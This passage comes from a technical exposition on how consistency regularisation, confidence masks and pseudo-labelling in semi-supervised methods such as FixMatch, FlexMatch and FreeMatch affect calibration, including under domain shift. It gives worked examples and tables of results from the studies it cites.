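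Segmentation needs somewhat fewer labelled images, since each one supplies many pixels. Kirscher and colleagues found that their calibration results largely stabilised with at least 25 labelled images for fitting the correction. Those images came from the same held-out pool as the clean test images. A team with 25 labelled scans from its own hospital would still not know how well calibrated its model is at another hospital.

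## What consistency regularisation does to confidence

A network that labels a photograph "cyclist" should usually give the same label after someone slightly tilts or darkens it. Consistency regularisation turns this expectation into a training loss that needs no labels. Let $q$ and $p$ be the network's class probabilities for two altered versions, or views, of an unlabelled image. The loss grows with the difference between $q$ and $p$.

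### Ways to compare two predictions

The simplest choice is the squared difference:

$$L_{\text{sq}}=\sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2$$

A second form treats $q$ as a soft target, meaning one that keeps all its probabilities, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from it:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Both losses are zero whenever the two predictions match, however uncertain they are.

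Cross-entropy to a hard target keeps only the most probable class in $q$, here called $c$:

$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log p_c$$

FixMatch, a semi-supervised method from 2020, uses this form. It takes $c$ from a mildly altered view, such as a flipped or cropped image, and $p$ from a heavily distorted one. If the model gives class $c$ a probability of 0.6 on both views, the predictions agree, but the loss is still 0.51. The loss approaches zero only as $p_c$ approaches 1.

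Papers often write the soft-target loss as a cross-entropy too, $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, which equals the divergence plus the entropy of $q$. If the target is fixed, its entropy is constant, so the two versions have the same gradient. If training also changes the target, it can lower the cross-entropy by making $q$ more confident.

### Stop-gradient, averaged teachers and sharpening

A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the target as a constant during each update, so only the other prediction changes. Loh and colleagues note that most semi-supervised methods based on pseudo-labels use one.

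Mean Teacher, which Tarvainen and Valpola introduced in 2017, takes its targets from a separate network. This network, the teacher, is a running average of the one in training, the student. After every step its weights change to

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the current student contributes 1% to the new teacher, and the student from 100 steps ago contributes about 0.4%. Loh and colleagues point out that an ordinary stop-gradient is the special case $\gamma=0$, where the teacher is a copy of the current student.

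Averaging several networks' predictions can't produce a confidence above their average confidence, and it produces a lower one if they favour different classes. Mean Teacher instead keeps a running average of one network's weights, so it has no such guarantee. Loh and colleagues used averaged weights to get better-calibrated pseudo-labels, but they knew of no formal proof that this running average behaves like an ensemble.

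Sharpening changes the target itself. It raises each probability to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is a temperature below 1, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\text{sharpen}(q)_k=\frac{q_k^{1/t}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/t}}$$

Sharpening at temperature $t=0.5$ squares the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives the sharpened target (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). This is the same as doubling the logits. As $t$ approaches zero, the target approaches a hard label.

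If the network learns to match this target, sharpening its new prediction gives a target of 0.94, and a third round gives 0.996. Confidence has risen from 0.60 to almost 1 with no new evidence about the image. In practice, the labelled images and the other unlabelled ones can limit this increase.

### Agreement without correctness

Suppose an image shows a cyclist. One network assigns probabilities of 0.98 to pedestrian, 0.01 to cyclist and 0.01 to car in both views. Another assigns (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) to the same classes in the first view and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) in the second, so its top prediction is correct both times. The table compares their losses, using the first view's prediction as the target.

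| Loss | Confidently wrong | Hesitantly right |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.02 |
| Divergence from the soft target | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy to the hard target | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy to the true class | 4.61 | 0.69 |

All three consistency losses are lower for the network that is wrong. Only a comparison with the true class reverses the order, and the true class of an unlabelled image is unknown. A network could reduce the soft losses to zero by making the same prediction for every image. Training on the labelled images rules that out, but a few labels per class leave many errors uncorrected. Agreement between views therefore doesn't show that a prediction is right, although disagreement can be a useful sign of error.

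### Agreement and sharpening have different effects

For cross-entropy with a fixed target, the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Suppose both views give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With the soft target, the gradient is zero and the confidence stays at 0.6. The gradient for the leading class is −0.18 with the sharpened target and −0.40 with the hard target, so training raises that logit in both cases. Since the views already agree, this increase in confidence comes entirely from the choice of target.

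If the views disagree, a soft target can lower confidence as well as raise it. For example, a prediction of 0.9 moves down towards a target of 0.6. When one view is mildly altered and the other heavily distorted, soft consistency will more often raise confidence on distorted images towards its level on clean ones, because networks tend to be less confident on distorted images. This increase in confidence is appropriate only if accuracy rises too.

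Soft targets don't guarantee calibration, because the labelled loss also pushes confidence up and consistency can spread that higher confidence to unlabelled images. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) tested SimMatch, a semi-supervised method with soft targets, on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels. It got 15.5% of unshifted test images wrong and had an ECE of 9.6%. A network with the same errors and a confidence of 1 on every image would have an ECE of 15.5%. SimMatch has other components, so its overconfidence can't be attributed to soft consistency alone.

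*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which compared variants of FixMatch, also provides evidence that the target matters. Its method replaces the single target distribution with a set of plausible ones, and so commits less firmly to one class. The paper reports better calibration than with ordinary probabilistic targets, without extra labelled data for calibration.

Using CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, Loh and colleagues varied the sharpening temperature in PAWS, a semi-supervised method that classifies images by their similarity to labelled ones. They also varied other settings, including the temperature of the similarity scores. Settings with lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy, but the trend was noisy. Loh and colleagues caution that none of these settings changes calibration in isolation.

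### From invariance to calibration under shift

The case for consistency under domain shift starts from an ideal network. Suppose the shift turns each source image $x$ into a target image $s(x)$ of the same true class, and the network gives exactly the same probabilities for both. Every prediction then keeps its class, confidence and correctness, so the ECE is the same in both domains. Applying this argument to a real network requires accepting four premises.

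Consistency regularisation assumes that altering an image preserves its true class. This holds for a slight rotation, but heavy blur can make a cyclist indistinguishable from a pedestrian. A well-calibrated network should then become less confident, but consistency regularisation trains it to stay as confident as before. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in supervised training. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 images with five kinds of distortion, such as rotation and shearing, and kept the original label at full confidence. Accuracy on clean images dropped significantly as they allowed stronger distortions. Using less confident labels for stronger distortions avoided the drop.

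The consistency loss covers only the training images. A large unlabelled set makes the learned invariance more likely to hold on new images, but it is never exact, and confidence may carry over better than accuracy. Suppose a network labels distorted images of cyclists with confidence 0.95 because training made its predictions stable, but it now mistakes more of them for pedestrians. Its predictions for each image are consistent, but its confidence is too high.

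Consistency regularisation can help with a domain shift that resembles the alterations used in training. For example, if training varies the colours of tissue slides, a network may learn to ignore differences in a new hospital's stain. Flips and crops would not teach it to do this because they leave the colours unchanged. Colour changes, in turn, would not prepare it for a scanner with poorer focus. The loss does not directly constrain predictions under shifts outside the range of the alterations.

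A perfectly invariant model has the same expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted images as on source images, so it is calibrated under shift only if it is already calibrated in the source domain. If hard targets have made the network overconfident on source images, it will be equally overconfident on the shifted ones.

### AugMix and later tests

The best-known early test of this idea is AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues published in 2020. AugMix applies random chains of simple alterations to an image, blends the altered versions with the original, and adds a loss that penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and altered images. The method is supervised, so the labelled loss ties the training images to their true classes, whereas in semi-supervised learning the targets for unlabelled images may be wrong.

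Qin and colleagues retested AugMix in 2023, with one chain of alterations instead of the original three. They compared it with RandAug, which trains on images with one random alteration and has no consistency loss. The test images had 17 kinds of corruption, none of them used in training, at five levels of severity. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results in percent.

| Supervised training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
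|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added alterations | 79.5 | 52.0 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| RandAug | 82.0 | 63.0 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| AugMix | 81.1 | 64.3 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| AugMix with softened labels | 81.9 | 65.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The benefit extended to corruptions that were absent from training, so the alterations don't have to match the shift exactly. RandAug accounted for a large part of the benefit, which suggests that varied training images help even without a consistency loss. The comparison doesn't isolate how much such a loss would add.

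On corrupted images, AugMix raised the network's accuracy more than its confidence. Average confidence rose from about 70% without AugMix to 75% with it, assuming that all the gaps between confidence and accuracy were overconfidence. With softened labels, average confidence was again at most 70%, while accuracy stayed near its AugMix level, which closed most of the remaining gap. Qin and colleagues set the confidence of these labels by checking calibration on validation images distorted to the same degree. This took 5,000 labelled images, far more than many semi-supervised projects have.

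AugMix's calibration got steadily worse as corruptions became more severe, but softened labels reduced the decline. On ImageNet, where training data are more plentiful, ECE under corruption was already low at 4.9% with AugMix and fell to 4.2% with softened labels. When Qin and colleagues trained on fewer ImageNet images, calibration with full-confidence labels got significantly worse, which suggests that such labels may also harm calibration in settings with few labels.

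Training for stability can also harm calibration on unshifted images. Qin and colleagues tested adversarial training, which adds tiny changes to the training images, chosen to mislead the network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered ECE from 17.6% to 13.5% on corrupted images but raised it from 6.1% to 8.0% on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

All of these shifted images were artificially corrupted. Sagawa and colleagues tested natural shifts but didn't measure calibration, so their results can't show whether the benefit extends to a new camera or hospital.

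### Why MixMatch was well calibrated

Mishra and colleagues compared several semi-supervised methods on ordinary photographs and satellite images, with no domain shift between training and test. They found MixMatch (2019) surprisingly well calibrated. They grouped it with consistency-based methods, unlike FixMatch and its relatives FlexMatch and FreeMatch, which use hard pseudo-labels. They linked the overconfidence of those three to hard targets reducing min-entropy.

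MixMatch was also much less accurate than the other three methods. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, its error rate was 37.7%, compared with 31.3% for FixMatch, 28.3% for FlexMatch and 23.9% for FreeMatch. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with 20 labels, its error rate was 28.8%, compared with 11.9%, 7.9% and 4.7% for the others in the same order. The gap was smaller on STL-10, a set of photographs, with 100 labels, where MixMatch's error rate was 11.4% and the others' were between 8.1% and 8.8%. A doctor using a model like this could trust its confidence more but would have to review many more cases.

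MixMatch's good calibration doesn't show that consistency improves calibration, because MixMatch combines several techniques. It averages the predictions for several altered copies of an image, sharpens the average to make a training target, and then uses mixup to blend pairs of images and their labels. Suppose two copies give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the only other class is "cyclist". The average is 0.70, and sharpening at temperature 0.5 raises it to 0.84. Averaging lowers the target's confidence when the copies disagree, sharpening raises it, and mixup spreads probability over two classes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that averaging and mixup may explain the good calibration.

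Methods closer to plain consistency would give a better test. Mishra and colleagues list error rates for Mean Teacher and the Π-model, which penalises the squared difference between two predictions. They left these methods out of the calibration comparison because each would have needed 18 training runs of about ten hours each.

*CaliMatch* (2025) compares semi-supervised models, including MTC, which trains a detector for unknown classes alongside MixMatch. The unlabelled images included unknown classes, but the classification test used only known ones. With 30% of the unlabelled images from unknown classes, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.046 for MTC, 0.234 for FixMatch and 0.340 for supervised training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MTC had a higher ECE than FixMatch (0.054 against 0.029), so its advantage over FixMatch depends on the dataset.

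*CaliMatch* also credits mixup for MTC's calibration, and one of its other experiments supports this. Adding mixup to OpenMatch, a relative of FixMatch, lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.115 to 0.060 while accuracy stayed about the same. Both versions used consistency regularisation, so it can't account for the difference.

Mixup can also lower confidence too far. *Co-Mixup* (2021) found that supervised networks trained with mixup tended to be underconfident. Basic mixup raised ECE from 3.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 5.9% to 1.2% on ImageNet. MixMatch's low calibration error may therefore depend on a balance between sharpening and mixup that suits some datasets better than others. Domain shift could upset that balance by lowering accuracy more than confidence. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor *CaliMatch* tested MixMatch's calibration on shifted images of known classes.

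## What confidence masks and pseudo-labels do to confidence

Training on a hard target raises confidence even when both views of an image already agree, and if the target is wrong, it raises confidence in the wrong label. Methods that use hard targets therefore usually add a confidence mask, which includes an unlabelled image in the loss only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The mask excludes many wrong labels, but it depends on the same confidence that the training inflates.

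### FixMatch step by step

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labels, consistency regularisation and a mask in a single loss. Each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, and handles each unlabelled image as follows.

1. **Weak view.** The program flips the image half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%. The network predicts probabilities $q$ for this view.
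2. **Pseudo-label.** The most probable class in $q$, here called $c$, becomes the image's label.
3. **Threshold.** If the probability of $c$ is below 0.95, the image adds nothing to the loss in this step.
4. **Strong view.** The program distorts the image heavily, for example by rotating it, changing its contrast and blanking out a patch. The network predicts probabilities $p$ for this view.
5. **Loss.** The image contributes $-\log p_c$, the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the strong view's prediction.

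For a batch of $n$ unlabelled images and a threshold $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\max_k q_{i,k}\ge\tau\bigr]\,\bigl(-\log p_{i,c_i}\bigr)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weak view gives "pedestrian" 0.97 and the strong view gives it 0.60. The image passes, and its loss is 0.51. With 0.90 on the weak view, the loss would be zero whatever the strong view gave.

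The summed unlabelled loss is divided by the total number of unlabelled images, 448, including those that fail the threshold. Few images pass early in training, so the labelled loss dominates. The unlabelled loss gains influence as the model's confidence rises, even if its accuracy does not.

The method depends on the difference between its weak and strong views. When Sohn and colleagues made both views weak, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. When they made both views strong, training diverged.

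They also varied the threshold, using one set of 250 labels from CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their results at the end of training, in percent. The unlabelled and test images came from the same source as the labelled ones.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images admitted | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 98.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
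| 0.99 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

A higher threshold gave more accurate pseudo-labels but admitted fewer of them, and 0.95 gave the lowest test error. At that threshold, 3.5% of the admitted labels were still wrong. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the network was learning from about 1,700 wrong labels.

The last row also shows overconfidence. A calibrated network would get at most 1% of its predictions wrong when its confidence is 0.99 or more, but this one got 2.1% wrong. The error rate in the 0.95 row is below 5%, but this doesn't show good calibration, because most of those images probably had confidence well above 0.95. Sohn and colleagues suggested adding better calibration to the method.

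### Changing the threshold or the weight

A fixed threshold discards many correct pseudo-labels, especially early in training and for difficult classes. Three later methods keep FixMatch's views and hard labels but change which images contribute to the loss and how much weight they get.

FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, count the unlabelled images that the network assigns to class $c$ with confidence above 0.95. If this count is $n_c$ and the largest count for any class is $n_{\max}$, the threshold is

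$$\tau_c=\frac{x}{2-x}\times 0.95,\qquad x=\frac{n_c}{n_{\max}}$$

If the counts are 900 for cars, 600 for pedestrians and 300 for cyclists, the thresholds are 0.95, 0.48 and 0.19. With three classes, confidence can't fall below one third, so every image the network labels "cyclist" enters training.

Early counts are unreliable because an untrained network may put most images into one class. FlexMatch therefore replaces $n_{\max}$ with the number of images that have not yet passed 0.95 when that number is larger. All the thresholds start near zero, so almost every image enters training at first.

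FlexMatch had a lower error rate than FixMatch on some datasets and a higher one on others. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, its error rate was 39.9%, compared with 46.4% for FixMatch. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 40 labels, its error rate was 8.2%, compared with 3.8% for FixMatch. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the SVHN result to too many wrong pseudo-labels at the start of training.

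FreeMatch drops the fixed value of 0.95 altogether. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, use a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images, $\bar{\tau}$, and scale it by the average probability $\bar{p}_c$ that the network gives each class:

$$\tau_c=\frac{\bar{p}_c}{\max_k\bar{p}_k}\,\bar{\tau}$$

If average confidence is 0.80 and the average class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the class thresholds are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Another loss term encourages the network to spread its predictions across the classes. Wang and colleagues justify the moving threshold by arguing that a well-calibrated model's confidence reflects how much it has learned, but they assume the model is calibrated, and the loss does not train it to be.

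SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight. Chen and colleagues track the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of confidence on the unlabelled images, and multiply the loss of an image with confidence $m$ by

$$w(m)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if } m<\mu\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a mean confidence of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an image with confidence 0.75 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with confidence 0.65 gets 0.14. Before computing the weights, the method also adjusts the probabilities so that rarely predicted classes count for more.

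Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a toy problem in which the points form two interlocking crescents and four are labelled. FixMatch left out about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch used more pseudo-labels, but about 16% of them were wrong. SoftMatch used nearly all the points and had the lowest error.

All these rules use confidence as the evidence that a pseudo-label is right. A wrong label with 0.99 confidence passes every threshold above and gets full weight in SoftMatch. The rules are better at recovering correct predictions with low confidence than at removing wrong ones with high confidence.

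Selection can also depend on agreement between predictions. *SpikeMatch* (Yang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses spiking networks, which pass on discrete pulses over several time steps and so make several predictions per image. It admits a pseudo-label only if the other predictions agree on its class. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, it reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for FreeMatch, 84.3% for SoftMatch and 68.0% for FixMatch on similar networks. These figures don't show whether the rule improves calibration.

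### How confident errors reinforce themselves

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network becomes more confident in its mistakes and is then harder to correct.

Suppose the model assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.96 on the weak view of a cyclist, so the image passes FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. On the strong view, it assigns 0.55 to pedestrian, 0.40 to cyclist and 0.05 to car. The loss gradients for the three logits are −0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, so training raises the pedestrian logit and lowers the correct one. Both views go through the same network, so the weak view's confidence in "pedestrian" will probably rise as well. The same update can raise the pedestrian probability for a similar image of a cyclist from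 0.93 to above the threshold, and that image then enters training with the same wrong label.

Labelled images and correct pseudo-labels counteract this, but only weakly when labels are few. Arazo and colleagues note that with 500 labels on CIFAR-10, a random batch of 100 images contains one labelled image on average, and they advise including a minimum number in every batch. FixMatch includes 64 labelled images in each batch, though a small labelled set then repeats very often.

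The confidence mask removes wrong pseudo-labels that have low confidence. The wrong pseudo-labels that remain are therefore the ones where confidence is most misleading, and the loss never compares them with the true labels.

A simplified model from Wang and colleagues shows how inflated confidence weakens the mask. Each image is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes, and each class's values follow a bell curve. The network's probability for the class with higher values is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, where $x$ is measured from the midpoint between the classes and $\beta$ grows as the network becomes more confident. If the curves are centred at −1 and 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the network is calibrated at $\beta=2$, and 84% of its predictions are right.

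At that setting, a threshold of 0.95 admits 33% of the images, and 2% of their labels are wrong. Tripling $\beta$ doesn't change any predicted class, so accuracy is still 84%. But the same threshold now admits 76% of the images, and 9% of their labels are wrong, more than the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 seems to allow.

A moving threshold doesn't fix this. *FreeMatch* and *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) both describe the rising threshold as a way to filter out wrong pseudo-labels later in training. In the example, average confidence and FreeMatch's threshold both rise from 0.84 to 0.94, yet the share of images admitted grows from 60% to 77%, and the share of wrong labels among them grows from 6% to 9%. A rising threshold filters out more errors only if accuracy improves along with confidence.

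Experiments suggest that early pseudo-label mistakes matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. The bias was worse with fewer labels, and better pseudo-labels at the start improved the final result. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels, changing only the random seed, and error rates ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. Lasting effects of early pseudo-labels could explain that spread, but so could other random differences between the runs.

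Arazo and colleagues also showed that restraining the targets helps. They used soft pseudo-labels with no threshold, and adding mixup lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 11.4% to 7.2%. With only 500 labels, the error rate with mixup was still 32.1%. The improvement with mixup shows that wrong labels did less damage, but error rates don't measure how well calibrated the network became.

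### When both views agree, the loss is an entropy

Mishra and colleagues showed in 2024 that, apart from the problem of wrong labels, the FixMatch loss rewards certainty itself on most of the images it admits. Their derivation divides these images by whether their two views give the same top class.

Let $c$ again be the weak view's top class and $p$ the strong view's probabilities. If $c$ is also the strong view's top class, then $p_c$ is the largest of these probabilities, so

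$$-\log p_c=-\log\max_k p_k$$

The right-hand side is the min-entropy of $p$. The loss now depends only on how confident the strong view's prediction is, and not on the pseudo-label or the true class.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, is the average of $-\log p_k$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Min-entropy is the smallest of these values, so it never exceeds Shannon entropy. For the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the min-entropy is 0.51 and the Shannon entropy is 0.90.

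If the views disagree, the loss remains an ordinary cross-entropy that pulls the strong view's prediction towards the weak view's class, which can correct a mistake caused by the distortion. But Mishra and colleagues found that, after some iterations, the views agreed on more than 80% of the admitted images in each of FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. They conclude that the unlabelled training is approximately min-entropy minimisation.

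They also argue that min-entropy harms calibration more than Shannon entropy does, because it pushes harder on uncertain predictions. The case of two classes shows when this is true. Let $z$ be the leading class's logit minus the other's, so that the leading class has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sizes of the two gradients with respect to $z$ are

$$\text{min-entropy: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{Shannon entropy: } p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

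| Confidence $p$ | Min-entropy gradient | Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When the leading class has a probability near 0.5, Shannon entropy barely affects the prediction, and the labelled loss can still determine which class wins. Min-entropy has its strongest effect there, pushing the prediction towards whichever class is slightly ahead. Above about 0.78, Shannon entropy pushes harder than min-entropy.

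A mask with a threshold of 0.95 removes images that are uncertain in the weak view, which are the ones the argument fits best. But the mask depends only on the weak view, while the gradient acts on the strong view. If the weak view gives 0.96 and the strong view 0.60, the gradient from min-entropy is four times as large as it would be from Shannon entropy. This is most likely early in training, before the network can handle heavy distortion. Once the strong views also reach 0.9, min-entropy gives the smaller gradient. FlexMatch and FreeMatch are more prone to the larger gradients at the start, because their thresholds begin low and admit images that are uncertain in both views.

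Both entropy losses can cause overconfidence, regardless of which has the larger gradient, because both gradients are positive at every confidence between 0.5 and 1 and so keep pushing confidence toward 1. Cross-entropy on a correctly classified labelled image has the same gradient as min-entropy, $1-p$. But on a misclassified labelled image, cross-entropy lowers the wrong class's probability, while the unlabelled loss raises a wrong class's probability whenever both views agree on that class.

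### How overconfident the networks become

Mishra and colleagues measured the effect on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, which they fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They ran each method with three random seeds and averaged the results from each run's best checkpoint. The table gives their results, in percent, on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, two per class. The average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if every gap between confidence and accuracy is due to overconfidence.

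| Method | Error | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 31.28 | 27.77 | 96.5 |
| FlexMatch | 28.27 | 21.95 | 93.7 |
| FreeMatch | 23.92 | 18.27 | 94.4 |
| FixMatch with penalty | 27.57 | 21.56 | 94.0 |
| FlexMatch with penalty | 26.49 | 19.74 | 93.3 |
| FreeMatch with penalty | 21.36 | 14.86 | 93.5 |

The three original methods are right on 69% to 76% of the test images, with an average confidence of about 94% to 97%. Their ECEs differ largely because their accuracies differ. FixMatch has the highest threshold and the highest ECE, so the low early thresholds of the other two can't be the main cause of overconfidence here.

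The high confidence comes with larger logits. On one class of STL-10, a network trained only on the labelled images produced logits from about −7 to 10, while FreeMatch's ranged from about −10 to 15. In reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100, all three semi-supervised methods were more accurate but less well calibrated than a network trained only on labelled images. Semi-supervised training does not always worsen calibration, however. In the *CaliMatch* comparison, where the unlabelled images included unknown classes, FixMatch had a lower ECE than supervised training.

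The penalty in the lower half of the table is Mishra and colleagues' test of their diagnosis. It acts on the unlabelled images whose two views agree, where the hidden min-entropy is at work. For logits $l_1,\dots,l_K$ and a margin $m$, it adds

$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\ \max_j l_j-l_k-m\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero as long as the top logit leads every other by no more than $m$. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and a margin of 2, the leads are 3 and 4, so the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. Training then reduces the leads.

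If the largest logit never led any other by more than $m$, confidence could not exceed $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$. A margin of 6 would cap it at 0.98 with ten classes but at 0.80 with a hundred. If confidence on the weak views were capped at 0.80, no image would pass a threshold of 0.95, so the margin has to suit both the number of classes and the mask's threshold. The cap is only approximate because the penalty discourages larger leads without forbidding them.

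Adding the penalty lowered average ECE in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels, and lowered the error rate in 16. The drop in ECE varied a lot. FreeMatch's ECE on STL-10 with 40 labels fell from 10.49% to 3.74%, while FixMatch's with 100 labels fell only from 5.83% to 5.64%, far less than the variation between seeds.

These results support the penalty more than the explanation behind it, because limiting logit differences would reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. The table also suggests that most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from higher accuracy. FixMatch's ECE fell by 6.2 percentage points, of which 3.7 came from fewer errors and 2.5 from lower confidence. FlexMatch's average confidence fell by only 0.4 points. Even with the penalty, all three methods remained overconfident by about 15 to 22 points.

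A more specific test extended the penalty to images whose views disagree, which should not help if min-entropy is the cause. For FreeMatch, the extension raised ECE from 14.86% to 20.86% and the error rate from 21.36% to 27.44%, as this explanation predicts. For FixMatch with 200 labels, it lowered both further, although Mishra and colleagues describe the extension as harmful in every configuration. The headings for FixMatch's error and ECE appear to be swapped in that comparison, but both numbers fell, so the improvement holds either way.

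### What a mask does under domain shift

The test images in all of these experiments came from the same source as the labelled ones, so the effect of a mask under shift has to be worked out by reasoning. The starting point is what a threshold promises. If a network is calibrated on the unlabelled images, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels it admits equals their average confidence:

$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\tau)=\mathbb{E}[\text{confidence}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\tau]\ \ge\ \tau$$

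If the model is calibrated on the images that pass through the confidence mask, a threshold of 0.95 guarantees that at least 95% of their pseudo-labels are right. Calibration on the labelled images isn't enough, especially under domain shift, when the images that pass may come from the target domain.

In the earlier fog example, the model had a confidence of 0.95 on 70 of 100 foggy images and got 49 of them right. A mask with a threshold of 0.95 would admit all 70, including the 21 with wrong pseudo-labels, and training would make the network more confident in those wrong labels.

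Suppose the target images in the two-class model are harder to tell apart, so the centres of the curves move from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5. Accuracy then falls from 84% to 69%. The table compares a fixed threshold of 0.95 with one set at the network's average confidence, as in FreeMatch. In each case, all the unlabelled images come from the named domain.

| Unlabelled images | Admitted at 0.95 | Wrong among them | Admitted at average confidence | Wrong among them |
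|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, calibrated ($\beta=2$) | 33% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Target, same network ($\beta=2$) | 19% | 13% | 55% | 22% |
| Target, recalibrated ($\beta=1$) | 0.8% | 4% | 48% | 20% |

The fixed threshold admits fewer target images, which gives some protection, but 13% of their pseudo-labels are wrong instead of the 5% or less that the threshold implies. The moving threshold falls with the network's confidence, so it admits almost as many images as before, and more than a fifth of their pseudo-labels are wrong.

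Recalibrating the network for the target domain makes pseudo-labels that pass a fixed threshold about as accurate as their confidence implies. But almost no images pass, because the network can label few target images reliably and calibration can't increase that number. The network therefore learns very little from the new domain. Recalibration helps a moving threshold far less, because that threshold selects images by comparing their confidence with the average, which doesn't ensure any particular accuracy.

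Per-class thresholds add another risk. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for a class with few confident predictions, on the assumption that the class is hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues point out that these counts are a good guide to difficulty only when the classes are about equally common in the unlabelled data. If cyclists are rare in the target city, their threshold falls even if they are no harder to recognise. It also falls if cyclists there look unfamiliar to the network, which is when their pseudo-labels have become less reliable.

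When the unlabelled images come only from the source domain, the mask can work as intended throughout training. The shift occurs after training, when the network may carry its inflated confidence over to images on which it is less accurate. When the unlabelled images come from the target domain, the network also trains on its mistakes there. The mask favours target images that resemble the source, since those tend to get the highest confidence, and excludes many of the images from which the network could learn most about the new domain.

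A team can check whether the pseudo-labels are as accurate as the threshold implies by labelling a random sample of the images that pass the mask. In the fog example, 20 such labels would reveal about six errors, while a threshold of 0.95 implies at most one on average. A smaller gap takes more labels to detect: telling an error rate of 9% from one of 5% takes several hundred, more than many semi-supervised projects have in total.

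## Confidence on shifted images of known classes

Nearly all the figures on overconfidence in FixMatch and its relatives come from tests on source images. Domain shift should make the problem worse, because accuracy falls on shifted images and confidence falls by less. Semi-supervised training has already enlarged the logits, so confidence starts higher and falls more slowly. The gap between confidence and accuracy should therefore be wider than in a supervised network.

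Enlarged logits slow the fall in confidence because the softmax flattens out near 1. Suppose a network separates two classes, and fog halves the difference between its logits. If the difference was 2, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. If training had enlarged it to 6, confidence falls only from 0.998 to 0.95. The predicted classes are the same in both cases, so accuracy falls equally.

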